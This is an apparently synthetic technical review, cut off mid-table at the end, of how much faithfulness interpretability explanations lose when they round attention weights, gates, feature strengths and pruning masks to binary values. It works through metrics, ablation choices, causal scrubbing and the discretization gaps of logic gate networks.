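# How much faithfulness is lost when continuous model internals are binarized for explanation

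## What gets binarized and how the loss of faithfulness is measured

Binarizing a quantity inside a neural network means replacing a number that can take many values with one that can take only two. Explanations of neural networks routinely do this because a trained network is a long chain of arithmetic on real numbers, which nobody can read directly. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which algorithms trained networks carry out, translate this arithmetic into statements such as "this neuron is on inside a quotation" or "these forty connections do the task and the others do not". They then combine such statements into circuits (subsets of a model's components and connections said to produce a given behaviour), rules and short programs.

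A binarized explanation computes a different function from the network, so the two will sometimes disagree. Faithfulness usually means how well an explanation reproduces the model's behavior when run in its place. Measuring the faithfulness lost to binarization takes care, because most explanations also leave out large parts of the network, and a single score combines the two losses.

Much of the evidence concerns the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a small network called an MLP, which works on one position at a time. The last layer gives every possible next token a raw score called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

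### Four graded quantities

An attention head computes a score s for each position it can read from and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

a_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) targets the standard attention formula, in which each score is the dot product of a "query" vector and a "key" vector, divided by the square root of the number of entries in each vector. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Describing a head with these weights as "copies from the first token" leaves out a third of the weight.

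Gates belong mostly to recurrent networks, an older design that reads one token at a time and carries a running state h. A gate g fixes how much of the old state survives and how much a new candidate value c replaces:

g = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)),  h_new = g·h + (1 − g)·c

With z = 1.1, the gate is 0.75. If the old state is 4 and the candidate is 0, the new state is 3, but binarizing the gate to "keep" would leave it at 4. The error grows with each step, and after five such steps the real state has fallen to 0.95 while the binarized one is still 4.

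A neuron's activation is typically a weighted sum of its inputs with negative values cut off, f = max(0, w·x + b). Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that approximates the model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, x ≈ b + Σ f_j·d_j, where d_j is the direction of feature j and f_j its strength. Suppose a feature labelled "French text" has strength 0 on one token, 0.3 on another and 6 on a third. The label explains the difference between 0 and the other two values, but not the difference between 0.3 and 6. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) note in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* that people can interpret many SAE features only at high strengths, and that the continuous variation can carry information not captured by any label.

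Pruning masks differ from the other three in that they belong to the explanation method and not to the model. To find a circuit, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, attach to each connection a multiplier z between 0 and 1, and train the multipliers while the model's own weights stay fixed. (They draw the masks from the hard concrete distribution, which favours values of exactly 0 and 1.) The receiving component gets a blend of the connection's real signal y and its signal ỹ on an altered input:

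z·y + (1 − z)·ỹ

With y = 10, ỹ = 2 and z = 0.7, the component receives 7.6. Rounding the mask up to 1 restores the original model's value of 10, but rounding an activation moves the computation away from the original unless the activation is already at a permitted level.

### Ways of making them discrete

The simplest method is a fixed threshold. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest 0.5 for their masks, so a connection stays in the circuit only if its mask value is above 0.5. Thresholds also work on importance scores, as in ACDC, a search procedure that removes a connection whenever doing so changes the model's output by less than a chosen amount. The alternative is top-k, which keeps the k highest-scoring connections. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) calls the in-or-out result a "hard circuit" and the real-valued importances behind it a "soft circuit", and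 warns that the hard circuit can depend heavily on the threshold.

Argmax keeps only the largest value and sets it to 1. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, include it as a "hard-max" operation in the small programming language they translate transformers into. On attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, argmax and a threshold of 0.5 give the same result. On weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the threshold keeps nothing, while argmax keeps one position even though the other two hold 60% of the weight.

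Argmax can also select a function that isn't the closest match to the continuous unit. In a differentiable logic gate network, each unit computes a weighted mixture of the 16 possible two-input logic functions during training. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes how the function with the largest weight replaces the mixture after training. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025) gives the example of a unit with weight 0.4 on "output A", 0.3 on "output B" and 0.3 on "A or B". On the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), the mixture yields 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 1. The nearest logic function is "A or B", which yields 0, 1, 1 and 1. Argmax selects "output A", which gets the second input wrong, because the weight on functions that yield 1 there is divided between "output B" and "A or B".

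Rounding activations to two fitted levels does less damage than rounding them to 0 and 1, which are seldom sensible values. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) insert a step function at each unit, with a low level ℓ and a high level r. Activations below the midpoint (ℓ + r)/2 become ℓ, and the rest become r. If a neuron's values cluster around 0.5 and 6, those become the levels, and activations of 5 and 7 both become 6.

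All of these can happen during or after training. Gao and colleagues binarize their pruning masks during training. They apply a step function in the forward pass and use a smooth substitute only to compute gradients, which is a variant of the straight-through estimator, so each mask is already 0 or 1 when they compute the loss.

### Measures of faithfulness

Suppose a model gives the correct answer, A, a probability of 0.9 and another answer, B, a probability of 0.1. The explanation, run on the same input, gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Four common measures give different estimates of how much faithfulness is lost.

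| Measure | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Σ p·log(p/q), with p the model's probabilities and q the explanation's | 0.23 |
| Logit difference recovered | explanation's logit gap between A and B, as a share of the model's | 18% |
| Increase in loss | log p − log q for the correct answer | 0.41 |
| Match accuracy | share of inputs on which both give the same top answer | counts as a match |

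KL divergence compares the explanation's output distribution with the model's, including the model's mistakes, and is zero only when the distributions are equal. Loss measures performance against the correct answer, and *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) treats KL divergence and loss as separate notions of performance. The difference matters when the model is wrong. If B had been the correct answer in the example, the explanation's loss would have been 1.39 lower than the model's, and a study that measured only loss would have counted the disagreement as an improvement. Hayes and colleagues report loss as perplexity, its exponential, which rises by 50% in the example when A is correct.

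*Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) objects to KL divergence as the standard because computing it over the whole vocabulary penalizes a circuit for changes unrelated to the task. This is a fair objection when the circuit is meant to explain one narrow skill. It is weaker when the goal is to test whether the explanation still predicts the model, since an explanation can do the task well by a method the model does not use.

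A logit difference score above 100% means that the explanation separates the two answers more strongly than the model does, and a negative score means that it gives the wrong answer the higher logit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the order of the arithmetic affects the score. Averaging the logit differences first and then taking the percentage gave substantially lower scores than taking a percentage for each prompt and averaging those. Some single prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent, which happens when the model's own logit difference, the denominator, is close to zero.

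Averages also hide failures in opposite directions, because they cancel out. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) therefore reports the maximum and high percentiles of KL divergence over many inputs. Match accuracy also avoids cancellation, because each input either matches or does not. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) call it "hard faithfulness", as opposed to the "soft faithfulness" of a ratio of scores, and consider it closer to actual behaviour. Huang and colleagues use a strict version in which a program matches on an input only if its top prediction agrees with the model's at every position the model was trained to predict. They call a program causally faithful if it matches on at least 90% of inputs. A related result from Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, shows how much this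 strictness matters. Their best program for ranking items by frequency got 82.89% of single output tokens right but only 16.45% of complete answers.

### What replaces the missing parts

A circuit cannot run alone because components outside it feed into those inside. The experimenter therefore ablates the outside components, replacing their contributions with something uninformative. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the component's average over some set of inputs, and counterfactual ablation (also called "resample ablation" or "patching") uses its value on another input, usually one altered so that the correct answer changes. If a head contributes 5 on the current prompt, 4 on average and 1 on the altered prompt, zero ablation removes 5 units of signal, mean ablation removes 1 and counterfactual ablation removes 4.

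*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a component's neutral state. Mean and counterfactual values stay closer to what the rest of the network normally receives, and they preserve whatever is constant across the inputs. Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Their main case is a circuit in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, for sentences in which John and Mary go to a store and John buys flowers for someone, so the next word should be "Mary". Under zero ablation, the circuit must include the components that determine that a name comes next. Mean ablation preserves the constant output of those components, so the circuit only has to pick the right name. The circuit's discoverers used mean ablation of whole components and reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the logit difference. When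 Miller and colleagues ablated single connections instead, the median rose well above 100%. Switching from mean to counterfactual values lowered the scores.

There are arguments for both mean ablation and patching in counterfactual values. An appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, a 2022 proposal for testing explanations, describes a hypothetical model with a backup module that takes over whenever a main module outputs zero. If the main module's average output is also zero, both zero and mean ablation trigger the backup, and the main module looks useless. Patching in a value from another input doesn't trigger the backup, so performance drops as it should. Gao and colleagues object that patching between paired prompts leaves anything identical within each pair untested. Their pairs for one Python task share a variable name, so patching would miss the part of the circuit that copies the name, but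 mean ablation detects that part.

### The interchange test

Ablation tests the claim that a part does not matter. A binarized explanation makes a different claim, that a unit matters only through being on or off, which can be tested by replacing one of the unit's "on" values with another. If the claim is true, the replacement should not change the model's behaviour. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) lists testable predictions of this kind among the requirements for a valid mechanistic explanation.

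*Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by Lawrence Chan and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, turns the idea into a procedure. Its introductory example is a small model that takes three numbers as input. According to the hypothesis, unit A represents whether the first number exceeds 3, unit B whether the second does, and unit D whether either does; the third number and unit C are irrelevant. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both start with a number above 3, so the experimenter may run the model on the first input with A's activation copied from the second. The experimenter may copy C's activation from any input. The algorithm works back from the output to the inputs, makes a random permitted replacement at every step, and compares the average loss with that of the original model.

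The binary claim is riskier because it permits more swaps. The claim that A encodes "greater than 3" permits swapping its activation on 5 for its activation on 8, whereas a hypothesis that A encodes the first number would permit swaps only between inputs that share that number. If A's activation is 0.9 on 5 and 2.4 on 8, and a later unit responds only to values above 2, the swap changes the output and shows that the binary claim is false. Gao and colleagues found a real case in a model that closes brackets in Python code. One unit has three meaningful levels, for outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. Swapping between the upper two would make the model produce the wrong closing bracket.

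Interchange is usually a harsher test than rounding to two levels. Rounding replaces each "on" value with the same typical value, much like mean ablation, while interchange replaces it with another "on" value chosen at random, much like counterfactual ablation. If the "on" values have variance v, rounding them to their mean gives an average squared error of v, and swapping them at random gives 2v.

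Redwood Research describes three limits of the test. It allows swaps only between inputs with exactly equal values under the hypothesis, so it suits yes-or-no features but not continuous ones. It cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. It can also fail to reject a false hypothesis, because random swaps can break up harmful correlations and make the scrubbed model look better than it should.

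Its scores also fall as explanations become more specific. For a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance, an explanation of what three attention heads check and where two of them get their information recovered 88% of performance, on a scale from 0% for randomly shuffled labels to 100% for the original model. Adding a claim about what the remaining head reads lowered this to 72%. One of the method's authors later listed, among the likely reasons for its low uptake, that it makes explanations look bad. The score also doesn't separate the loss caused by binarization from the loss caused by leaving things out. Swapping "equivalent" values tests the rounding and scrambling "irrelevant" inputs tests the omissions, but the procedure does both at once and returns one number.

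### Pruning loss and rounding loss

A small calculation separates pruning loss from rounding loss. Pruning loss is the faithfulness lost because an explanation leaves parts out. Rounding loss is the faithfulness lost because each part it keeps must take one of two values.

Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and its logit difference is the sum of three feature activations. The activations are 3.0, 1.5 and 0.5 on input 1, and 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5 on input 2. An explanation zero-ablates the third feature and treats the other two as "on", fixing each at its average over the two inputs (2.0 and 1.0).

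| Version | Logit difference, input 1 | Logit difference, input 2 | Average logit difference recovered | Mean KL divergence | Match accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 5.0 | 2.0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| Soft version (third feature removed) | 4.5 | 1.5 | 86% | 0.008 | 100% |
| Discrete version (the other two also rounded) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 86% | 0.035 | 100% |

The loss measured by KL divergence is 0.008 from pruning and 0.027 from rounding, so rounding accounts for about three quarters of the total. Average logit difference shows no loss from rounding, because rounding lowers the soft version's value by 1.5 on input 1 and raises it by 1.5 on input 2, and these changes cancel in the average. Match accuracy shows no loss from either step. Whether a study reports a small loss from binarization therefore depends partly on the measure it uses.

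Published tests most often lack the middle row. Without it, a reader can see that the explanation has a KL divergence of 0.035 from the model, but not how much of that comes from pruning and how much from rounding. A larger circuit can reduce pruning loss but not rounding loss, which requires more levels per feature. A proper test therefore needs separate scores for the full model, the soft version and the discrete version. In a real network, the split between the two losses can also depend on whether the experimenter prunes or rounds first, because the effects no longer simply add up.

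Masks need slightly different handling, because rounding a mask from 0.3 to 0 is itself pruning. It is useful to compare the circuit with its trained soft masks to the same circuit after rounding. The difference is the discretization gap, which *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) defines for logic networks as the change in task error when the network is converted to its argmax version. Theorists have split this gap further. If the masks were already 0 or 1 during training and the activations keep their graded values, nothing is rounded and all of the loss comes from pruning.

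The gap between a soft model and the discrete program extracted from it can be very large. Lee and colleagues study Transformer Programs, transformers whose restricted design lets researchers convert them into Python code after training. They score the soft model, the hard model and the extracted program separately because the three may disagree. Partway through training on addition, one soft model got 90.50% of complete answers right, while the program extracted from the same checkpoint got 14.16%. These scores measure accuracy rather than agreement, but they limit how often the program and the soft model can agree. If the test sets are comparable, the two could match on at most about 24% of inputs, the 14.16% the program got right plus the 9.50% the soft model got wrong. Someone who saw only the program's score might have concluded that the architecture could not learn addition.

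## What theory says about the cost of rounding

The error from rounding a number depends on how far the number moves and on how the rest of the network uses it. Binarizing an attention head can cause a large error even when the head puts 90% of its weight on one position, and can cause none when the weights are nearly flat. A few lines of arithmetic show why, and the same arithmetic appears in the theory of differentiable logic gate networks.

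### Attention weights

An attention head outputs a weighted average of "value" vectors, one for each position it reads. Suppose an explanation keeps some positions, drops the others, which hold a share d of the weight, and rescales the kept weights so that they add up to 1 again. Let K be the weighted mean of the kept values and D the weighted mean of the dropped ones. The original output is (1 − d)·K + d·D and the new output is K, so

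change in output = d · (K − D)

The loss from argmax depends on the values as well as the attention weights. With weights of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 on values of +1, −1, −1 and −1, the head outputs −0.2. Argmax keeps only the first position and outputs +1, which has the wrong sign. The shift of 1.2 matches the formula, 0.6 × (1 − (−1)). If all four values were +1, argmax would be exact despite the flat weights. A head with weight 0.9 on a value of +1 and 0.1 on a value of −30 outputs −2.1, and argmax again gives +1.

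*A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance* (Tzachristas, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives this formula for top-k attention and shows that d is the total variation distance between the old and new weights (half the sum of the absolute differences). It also shows that the KL divergence of the new weights from the old is log(1/(1 − d)), or 0.92 in the first example. The divergence of the old weights from the new is infinite whenever a dropped position had any weight, so the choice of direction matters when comparing attention patterns by KL divergence.

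Long texts make d large. If one position scores 5 points higher than 999 others with equal scores, it gets only 13% of the weight, because the small weights of the others add up. If it scores 10 points higher, it gets 96%. Tzachristas and colleagues derive the share of positions an explanation must keep for d to stay below a chosen limit, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. By their formula, a limit of 5% requires keeping about 74% of positions when the scores have a standard deviation of 1, and about 9% when it is 3. Real scores in BERT, an early Google language model, had heavier tails than the bell curve, so these figures are only a rough guide.

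Dropping positions is pruning. An explanation that keeps several positions and treats them as equally "attended" also rounds their weights. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on values of 4, 0 and 1, the head outputs 2.2. Dropping the third position and rescaling the other two weights to sum to 1 raises the output to 2.5, and then making those weights equal lowers it to 2.0. The pruning error of +0.3 and the rounding error of −0.5 partly cancel. Argmax keeps a single position, whose weight has to be 1, so all of its loss comes from pruning.

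### Masks on duplicated components

Suppose two identical components each add 3 to a logit when kept and 0 when ablated. With both masks at 0.5, each adds 1.5 in the soft circuit, for a total of 3. Because the masks are equal, rounding keeps both components or drops both, so the discrete circuit's total is 6 if the rule keeps masks exactly at the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. Keeping only one component would give the correct total, but no threshold can separate equal masks.

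This can happen without a tie. Ten duplicates with masks of 0.1 also add up to one full component, and rounding at a threshold of 0.5 removes all ten. Rounding changes each mask by only 0.1, but always in the same direction. If five of the masks had been 0.1 and five 0.9, the errors would have cancelled.

In the original model, both copies are fully on and add 6, so rounding both masks up would restore the model's behaviour but would make the circuit larger. Masks settle at intermediate values because training also penalizes circuit size, and half of each copy may be enough to keep the output close to the model's.

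### Feature strengths

For a feature that explanations treat as on or off, the question is which single number should stand for "on". Let the feature's strength when active have mean m and variance v. Replacing every active value with a constant r gives an average squared error of v + (m − r)², which is smallest when r = m. The error that remains, as a share of the feature's mean square, is

share lost = v / (m² + v)

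A feature that is equally often 1 or 3 when active has a mean of 2, a variance of 1 and a mean square of 5, so using the mean as the "on" level loses 20% of the mean square. Using 1 or 3 instead would double the loss. How often the feature is active makes no difference, since inactive values of zero add nothing to either the error or the mean square. The loss at the best "on" level depends on the spread of the active values relative to their mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, as in an exponential distribution, that loss is half.

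A larger dictionary doesn't reduce this loss by itself. If features vary independently and point in perpendicular directions, their errors and their mean squares both add across features, so the total share lost is a weighted average of the shares lost by each feature. The feature above would lose nothing, though, if it had separate levels for 1 and 3.

Squared error is also only a proxy for behaviour, because the same 20% error can affect some later units and not others. Replacing 1 and 3 with 2 does not change the output of a unit that tests whether the feature exceeds 0.5. But a unit that computes max(0, f − 2.5) outputs 0.5 when the feature f is 3, and after binarization it always outputs 0.

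### When binarizing is exact

The ReLU activation function, max(0, w·x + b), is partly binary, because a unit is on if its weighted sum is positive and off otherwise. An explanation that records which units are on and keeps the weighted sums reproduces the network exactly. Consider a network that computes max(0, x) − 3·max(0, x − 2). For x above 2, both units are on, and the output is x − 3(x − 2), or 6 − 2x. For x between 0 and 2, only the first is on, and the output is x. The on/off pattern determines the formula but not the output. Inputs of 4 and 5, for example, have the same pattern but give −2 and −4. An explanation that keeps the pattern but discards the formulas must again choose one "on" level per unit. An exact explanation can also be long, since n units can have up to 2ⁿ patterns, each with its own formula.

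Rounding a saturated gate introduces a small error that grows with each step. It changes a gate with input z by 1/(1 + exp(|z|)), which is only 0.0067 at z = 5. But if a gate of 0.9933 multiplies a stored value 100 times and nothing new is added, 51% of the value is left, whereas a binarized gate would have kept all of it. At z = 10, 99.5% is left. How saturated a gate must be for rounding to be accurate therefore depends on how many steps the network has to store a value.

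Rounding also loses nothing when a quantity takes only two values to begin with. The clearest example is logic gate networks, which during training replace each Boolean function with a smooth formula, such as a·b for "a and b". The formula agrees with the Boolean function whenever both inputs are 0 or 1, but differs from it on intermediate inputs. If a and b are both just above 0.5, the formula gives about 0.25, while rounding the inputs first gives 1. Kim (2026), in *Align Forward, Adapt Backward*, calculates the average difference for inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. It is 25% for gates that copy or negate one input, 21.9% for "and", "or" and their variants, and 16.7% for "exclusive or" and its negation. The difference can be smaller on real data. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 91.3% of pixels are nearly black or nearly white, and the difference lowered the accuracy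 of Kim's networks by only a few tenths of a percentage point.

### Selection and computation gaps

Logic gate networks have the fullest theory of rounding because they are designed to be rounded into a Boolean version that runs extremely fast on simple hardware. Kim divides the accuracy lost in the conversion into two parts. The selection gap comes from replacing each unit's mixture of gates with the gate of largest weight. The computation gap comes from then evaluating that gate on rounded inputs. Only the computation gap vanishes when the inputs are binary.

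For a single unit, Kim proves that the selection error is at most

(1 − top weight) × (largest difference between the chosen gate's output and any other gate's)

This is the attention formula with gates in place of positions. The earlier example from *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, with weights of 0.4 on "output A" and 0.3 each on "output B" and "A or B", reaches the bound on the input (0,1). The chosen gate, "output A", gives 0 and the other two give 1, so the error is 0.6, which is 1 minus the top weight. On (1,0), "A or B" agrees with the chosen gate, so the error is 0.3.

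A comparison of the candidates over all four inputs shows what argmax gives up.

| Version of the unit | Outputs on (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | Total absolute error | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft mixture | 0, 0.6, 0.7, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Output A" (argmax) | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| "Output B" | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1.1 | 0.65 |
| "A or B" (nearest) | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.7 | 0.25 |

*Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* traces the problem to overlap between the candidate gates. "A or B" agrees with "output A" on three of the four inputs, for example, so their weights partly support the same outputs. The paper replaces each unit's sixteen gate weights with four numbers, one for each row of its truth table. Rounding each number to 0 or 1 always yields the nearest gate. The benefit grows with depth. In convolutional networks five times the standard depth, trained to sort photographs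 into 100 classes, the new version was only a few percent more accurate than the old one before discretization, but more than 1.3 times as accurate afterward.

Small uncertainties compound with depth. Suppose each unit in a chain should copy its input, but outputs 0.05 for an input of 0 and 0.95 for an input of 1, so that it is never more than 0.05 from the gate that replaces it. Each unit shrinks the signal's distance from 0.5 by a tenth. After 20 units, an initial 1 has become 0.56, while the discretized chain still outputs 1.

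### Hedging during training

A soft unit can produce outputs that none of its gates can, like the 0.6 above. Kim calls this hedging. Training favors hedging when the blend lowers the loss, even if every gate would do badly on its own. The resulting error appears only when argmax picks one gate.

To test whether hedging causes the gap, Kim compared four training methods. Two blend the gates in the forward pass, and two pick a single gate and use a straight-through estimator for the gradients. One method in each pair also adds random "Gumbel" noise to the gate scores. Kim used MNIST digits with pixels already rounded to 0 or 1, so that the whole gap came from selection. At the highest temperature setting, which flattens the gate weights most, the gap between soft and discrete accuracy peaked at 24 percentage points for plain blending and 40 for blending with noise. It peaked at about 1 point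 for picking with noise and was always zero for plain picking, since the network trained this way is the same one used after training.

By the end of training, the two large gaps had shrunk to 0.6 and 2.1 points as units settled on single gates. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on when the blended network is discretized. At the worst moment in training, the discrete version would have looked hopeless, even though it was nearly equivalent by the end.

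Kim and *Mind the Gap* disagree about why Gumbel noise with a straight-through estimator shrinks the discretization gap. *Mind the Gap* reports a 98% reduction and attributes it to the noise, which it says steers training towards smoother regions of the loss. Kim credits the picking, because the same noise without picking made the gap worse. The digit results support Kim's explanation, but they rest on three training runs per setting, and the direct comparison of the two noisy methods is not statistically significant (p = 0.093). On binarized photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten classes, adding noise to blending reduced the gap. At the same temperature, the gap peaked at 9 points without noise and at 0.4 with it, so noise may help in some settings. Plain picking leaves no selection gap by definition, whatever the role of noise.

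### A small gap and a good discrete network

A discrete network can match its soft version perfectly and still perform poorly. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* separates the possible causes of poor performance by comparing four losses. For example, the losses might be 0.20 for the best possible soft network, 0.25 for the trained soft network, 0.40 for the trained network's argmax version, and 0.30 for the best possible discrete network.

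| Gap | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Training gap | trained soft loss − best soft loss | 0.05 |
| Relaxation gap | best soft loss − best discrete loss | −0.10 |
| Discretization gap | argmax loss − trained soft loss | 0.15 |
| Discrete optimality gap | argmax loss − best discrete loss (the sum of the other three) | 0.10 |

The relaxation gap is never positive, because a soft network can reproduce any discrete network by putting all its weight on single gates. The discretization gap can have either sign. If training had stopped at a soft loss of 0.40 and argmax had not changed the loss, the discretization gap would have been zero, but the discrete network's loss would still have been 0.10 higher than that of the best discrete network.

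The same paper's experiments show that the distinction matters in practice. Kim's CAGE method picks single gates during training and adjusts only how the gradients spread over the alternatives. On one small convolutional architecture for CIFAR-10, its discrete networks reached 63.3% accuracy, compared with 64.6% for ordinary blending followed by argmax. On two other architectures, CAGE was ahead by less than a percentage point.

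### Near-certain units that add up to a bad network

The central theorem of *Task-Aware Discretization* shows that argmax can fail completely even when the soft network is optimal and every unit has nearly all its weight on one gate. The proof uses a construction simple enough to check by hand.

Suppose the best prediction is 0.64, and a network predicts 0.64 times the sum of 100 units. Each unit has weight 0.99 on the gate "always 0" and 0.01 on "always 1", so it outputs 0.01. The units sum to 1, so the network makes the best prediction. Argmax sets every unit to 0, so the prediction falls to 0 and the squared loss rises by 0.64², or 0.4096. The loss rises by the same amount with a million units that are each 99.9999% certain. A discrete network with one unit at 1 and the rest at 0 would also have been optimal.

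Like the ten duplicated masks, these units each add a small error in the same direction. In Kim's analysis of whole networks, the bound on the change in loss depends on the *sum* over units of 1 minus the top weight. In the construction, that sum is 1 however many units there are, while the average and the maximum both shrink towards zero as units are added. A report that 99% of masks or gates have "converged" is therefore of little use for judging rounding loss unless it also gives how many there are and how much they influence the output.

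The theorem shows only that such networks exist. Errors in trained networks need not align so closely, though there is some evidence of a milder effect. *Learning Compact Boolean Networks* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) finds that often over 90% of units end training with at least 95% of their weight on one choice, yet converting all of them at once still lowers accuracy. The paper's remedy is to discretize the convolutional layers one at a time during training, starting with the first, so that later layers can adapt to binary inputs.

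A unit's confidence only weakly predicts how much harm rounding it does. In *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Thore Gerlach rounded single units in trained networks and recorded how the loss changed. Across layers and architectures, the entropy of a unit's gate weights (a measure of how undecided it is) had a rank correlation between 0.02 and 0.45 with the change in loss. A better predictor is the change in the unit's output multiplied by the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. For the argmax gate, its correlation with the actual change in loss was between 0.58 and 0.99.

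The better predictor can be used to identify rounding steps that will do harm, but not to find replacements reliably. When Gerlach used it to choose among all sixteen gates, the predicted improvements often turned out to be losses. Argmax usually moves a unit's output very little (the median squared change was about 0.000003), and a gradient describes such small changes well. The gates with the best predicted scores moved the output much further (a median of 0.42), too far for the gradient to be informative.

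Letting the rest of the network adapt helped more than carefully choosing which units to round first. On the small architecture above, fixing all gates at once two thirds of the way through training and continuing to train the remaining parts gave 66.4% accuracy. Fixing them gradually, guided by the gradient score, gave 66.3%, and waiting until the end of training gave 64.6%.

### The largest weight and the most useful operation

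Neural architecture search involves the same choice on a larger scale. In the DARTS method, each connection in a large network computes a weighted mixture of operations, such as a convolution (which transforms its input) and a skip connection (which passes it on unchanged). After training, DARTS keeps the operation with the largest weight on each connection. In *Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable NAS*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2021) tested whether that operation matters most to the network's accuracy. They fixed one connection to each operation in turn, retrained the rest of the network until it converged, and compared the accuracies.

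In a search space with only two operations, skip connection and convolution, the skip connection had the larger weight on 12 of 14 connections, but the network did better with the convolution on 7 of the 14. So the operation with the larger weight was the wrong choice on at least five connections.

Wang and colleagues explain this with a statistical argument. If all the connections in a block estimate roughly the same target, the best mixture gives more weight to the less noisy estimates. The skip connection passes on the output of an earlier mixture, which is already a good estimate, while a single convolution is noisier. For example, if their errors are independent with variances of 1 and 3, the best weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The mixture then has an error variance of 0.75, lower than that of either operation alone, so the convolution helps despite its smaller weight. But if argmax chooses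 the skip connection everywhere, no operation is left to compute the estimate that the skip connections were passing on.

An alternative is to remove each operation in turn and keep the one whose removal lowers accuracy most, with some retraining between decisions. On the standard DARTS search space, this reduced the test error on CIFAR-10 from 3.00% to 2.61%. Retraining between decisions while still choosing by weight gave 2.85%, so more than half of the improvement came from changing how operations were chosen. The difference was far larger in a space where one of the two operations outputs pure random noise. There, choosing by weight gave 7.20% error and choosing by effect on accuracy gave 2.64%. Fixing all the weights to be equal during the search and then choosing by effect did about as well, at 2.58%, which suggests that the learned weights had contributed little.

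### From task loss to agreement with a model

The formulas for single units hold for any weighted mixture, so they apply directly to attention heads and masks in an existing model. The result about picking during training also applies directly, and it covers the binary masks of Gao and colleagues. Methods that train soft masks leave a rounding gap that has to be measured, and experiments on circuits in language models have measured it.

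The measured accuracies carry over less well, because the logic gate and architecture-search studies measure how well the discrete network does its task. Two networks that are each right on 60% of inputs can agree on as few as 20%, if they never get the same input wrong. An explanation can therefore predict the model badly even when the discretization gap in accuracy is zero. The architecture-search figures are even less applicable, because DARTS retrains the chosen architecture before testing it. They show which operations were worth keeping, but they don't measure whether the smaller network behaves like the large one.

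Someone explaining a model also has less room to adapt to rounding. Engineers can retrain later layers to cope with binary inputs, but an analyst who did this would change the model being explained. The masks can still be adjusted because they are part of the explanation, so an analyst could fix some of them early and train the rest around them.

The four gaps also need reinterpreting. If the loss is KL divergence from the model, leaving every mask at 1 gives a loss of zero, and that setting is already discrete. Soft masks can then outperform hard ones only when circuit size is limited. If the limit is one component, a soft circuit can keep half of A and half of B, while a discrete circuit can include only one of them. The relaxation gap is largest for small circuits whose function is spread over many components, and disappears as the size limit loosens.

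## Ablation tests of learned masks rounded to circuits

Researchers who find circuits by training masks usually score only the rounded circuit, so their experiments seldom separate rounding loss from pruning loss. Readers can partly infer the rounding loss from the training method, because some methods leave many masks at intermediate values until training ends, while others use only 0 and 1 from the start.

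### Training and rounding a soft mask

Training changes only the masks, which can be applied to connections, attention heads or neurons. At every step, a faithfulness loss, such as KL divergence, measures the difference between the outputs of the masked and original models. Gradient descent then adjusts the masks to reduce the sum of this loss and a penalty on circuit size.

Mask values that are close to 0 but not exactly 0 can add up in a large model. Bhaskar and colleagues count 3.87 million connections in CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model from Meta. If every mask stopped at 0.0004, their sum would equal about 1,550 whole connections, more than in either of the circuits they found in that model.

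The hard concrete distribution avoids this by producing exact zeros and ones. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, use it in this form:

s = σ((log u − log(1 − u) + log α) / 0.66)

z = min(1, max(0, 1.2·s − 0.1))

Here σ(x) is the sigmoid 1/(1 + exp(−x)), u is a fresh random number between 0 and 1, and log α is the trained parameter. The second line stretches s to the range −0.1 to 1.1, then clips it, so values below 0 become exactly 0 and values above 1 become exactly 1. The penalty for each mask is the probability that it is not exactly 0, which is σ(log α + 1.58).

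| log α | Mask at the median draw | Chance of exactly 0 | Chance of exactly 1 | Penalty | Rounded to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 80% | 1% | 0.20 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.12 | 36% | 7% | 0.64 | 1 |
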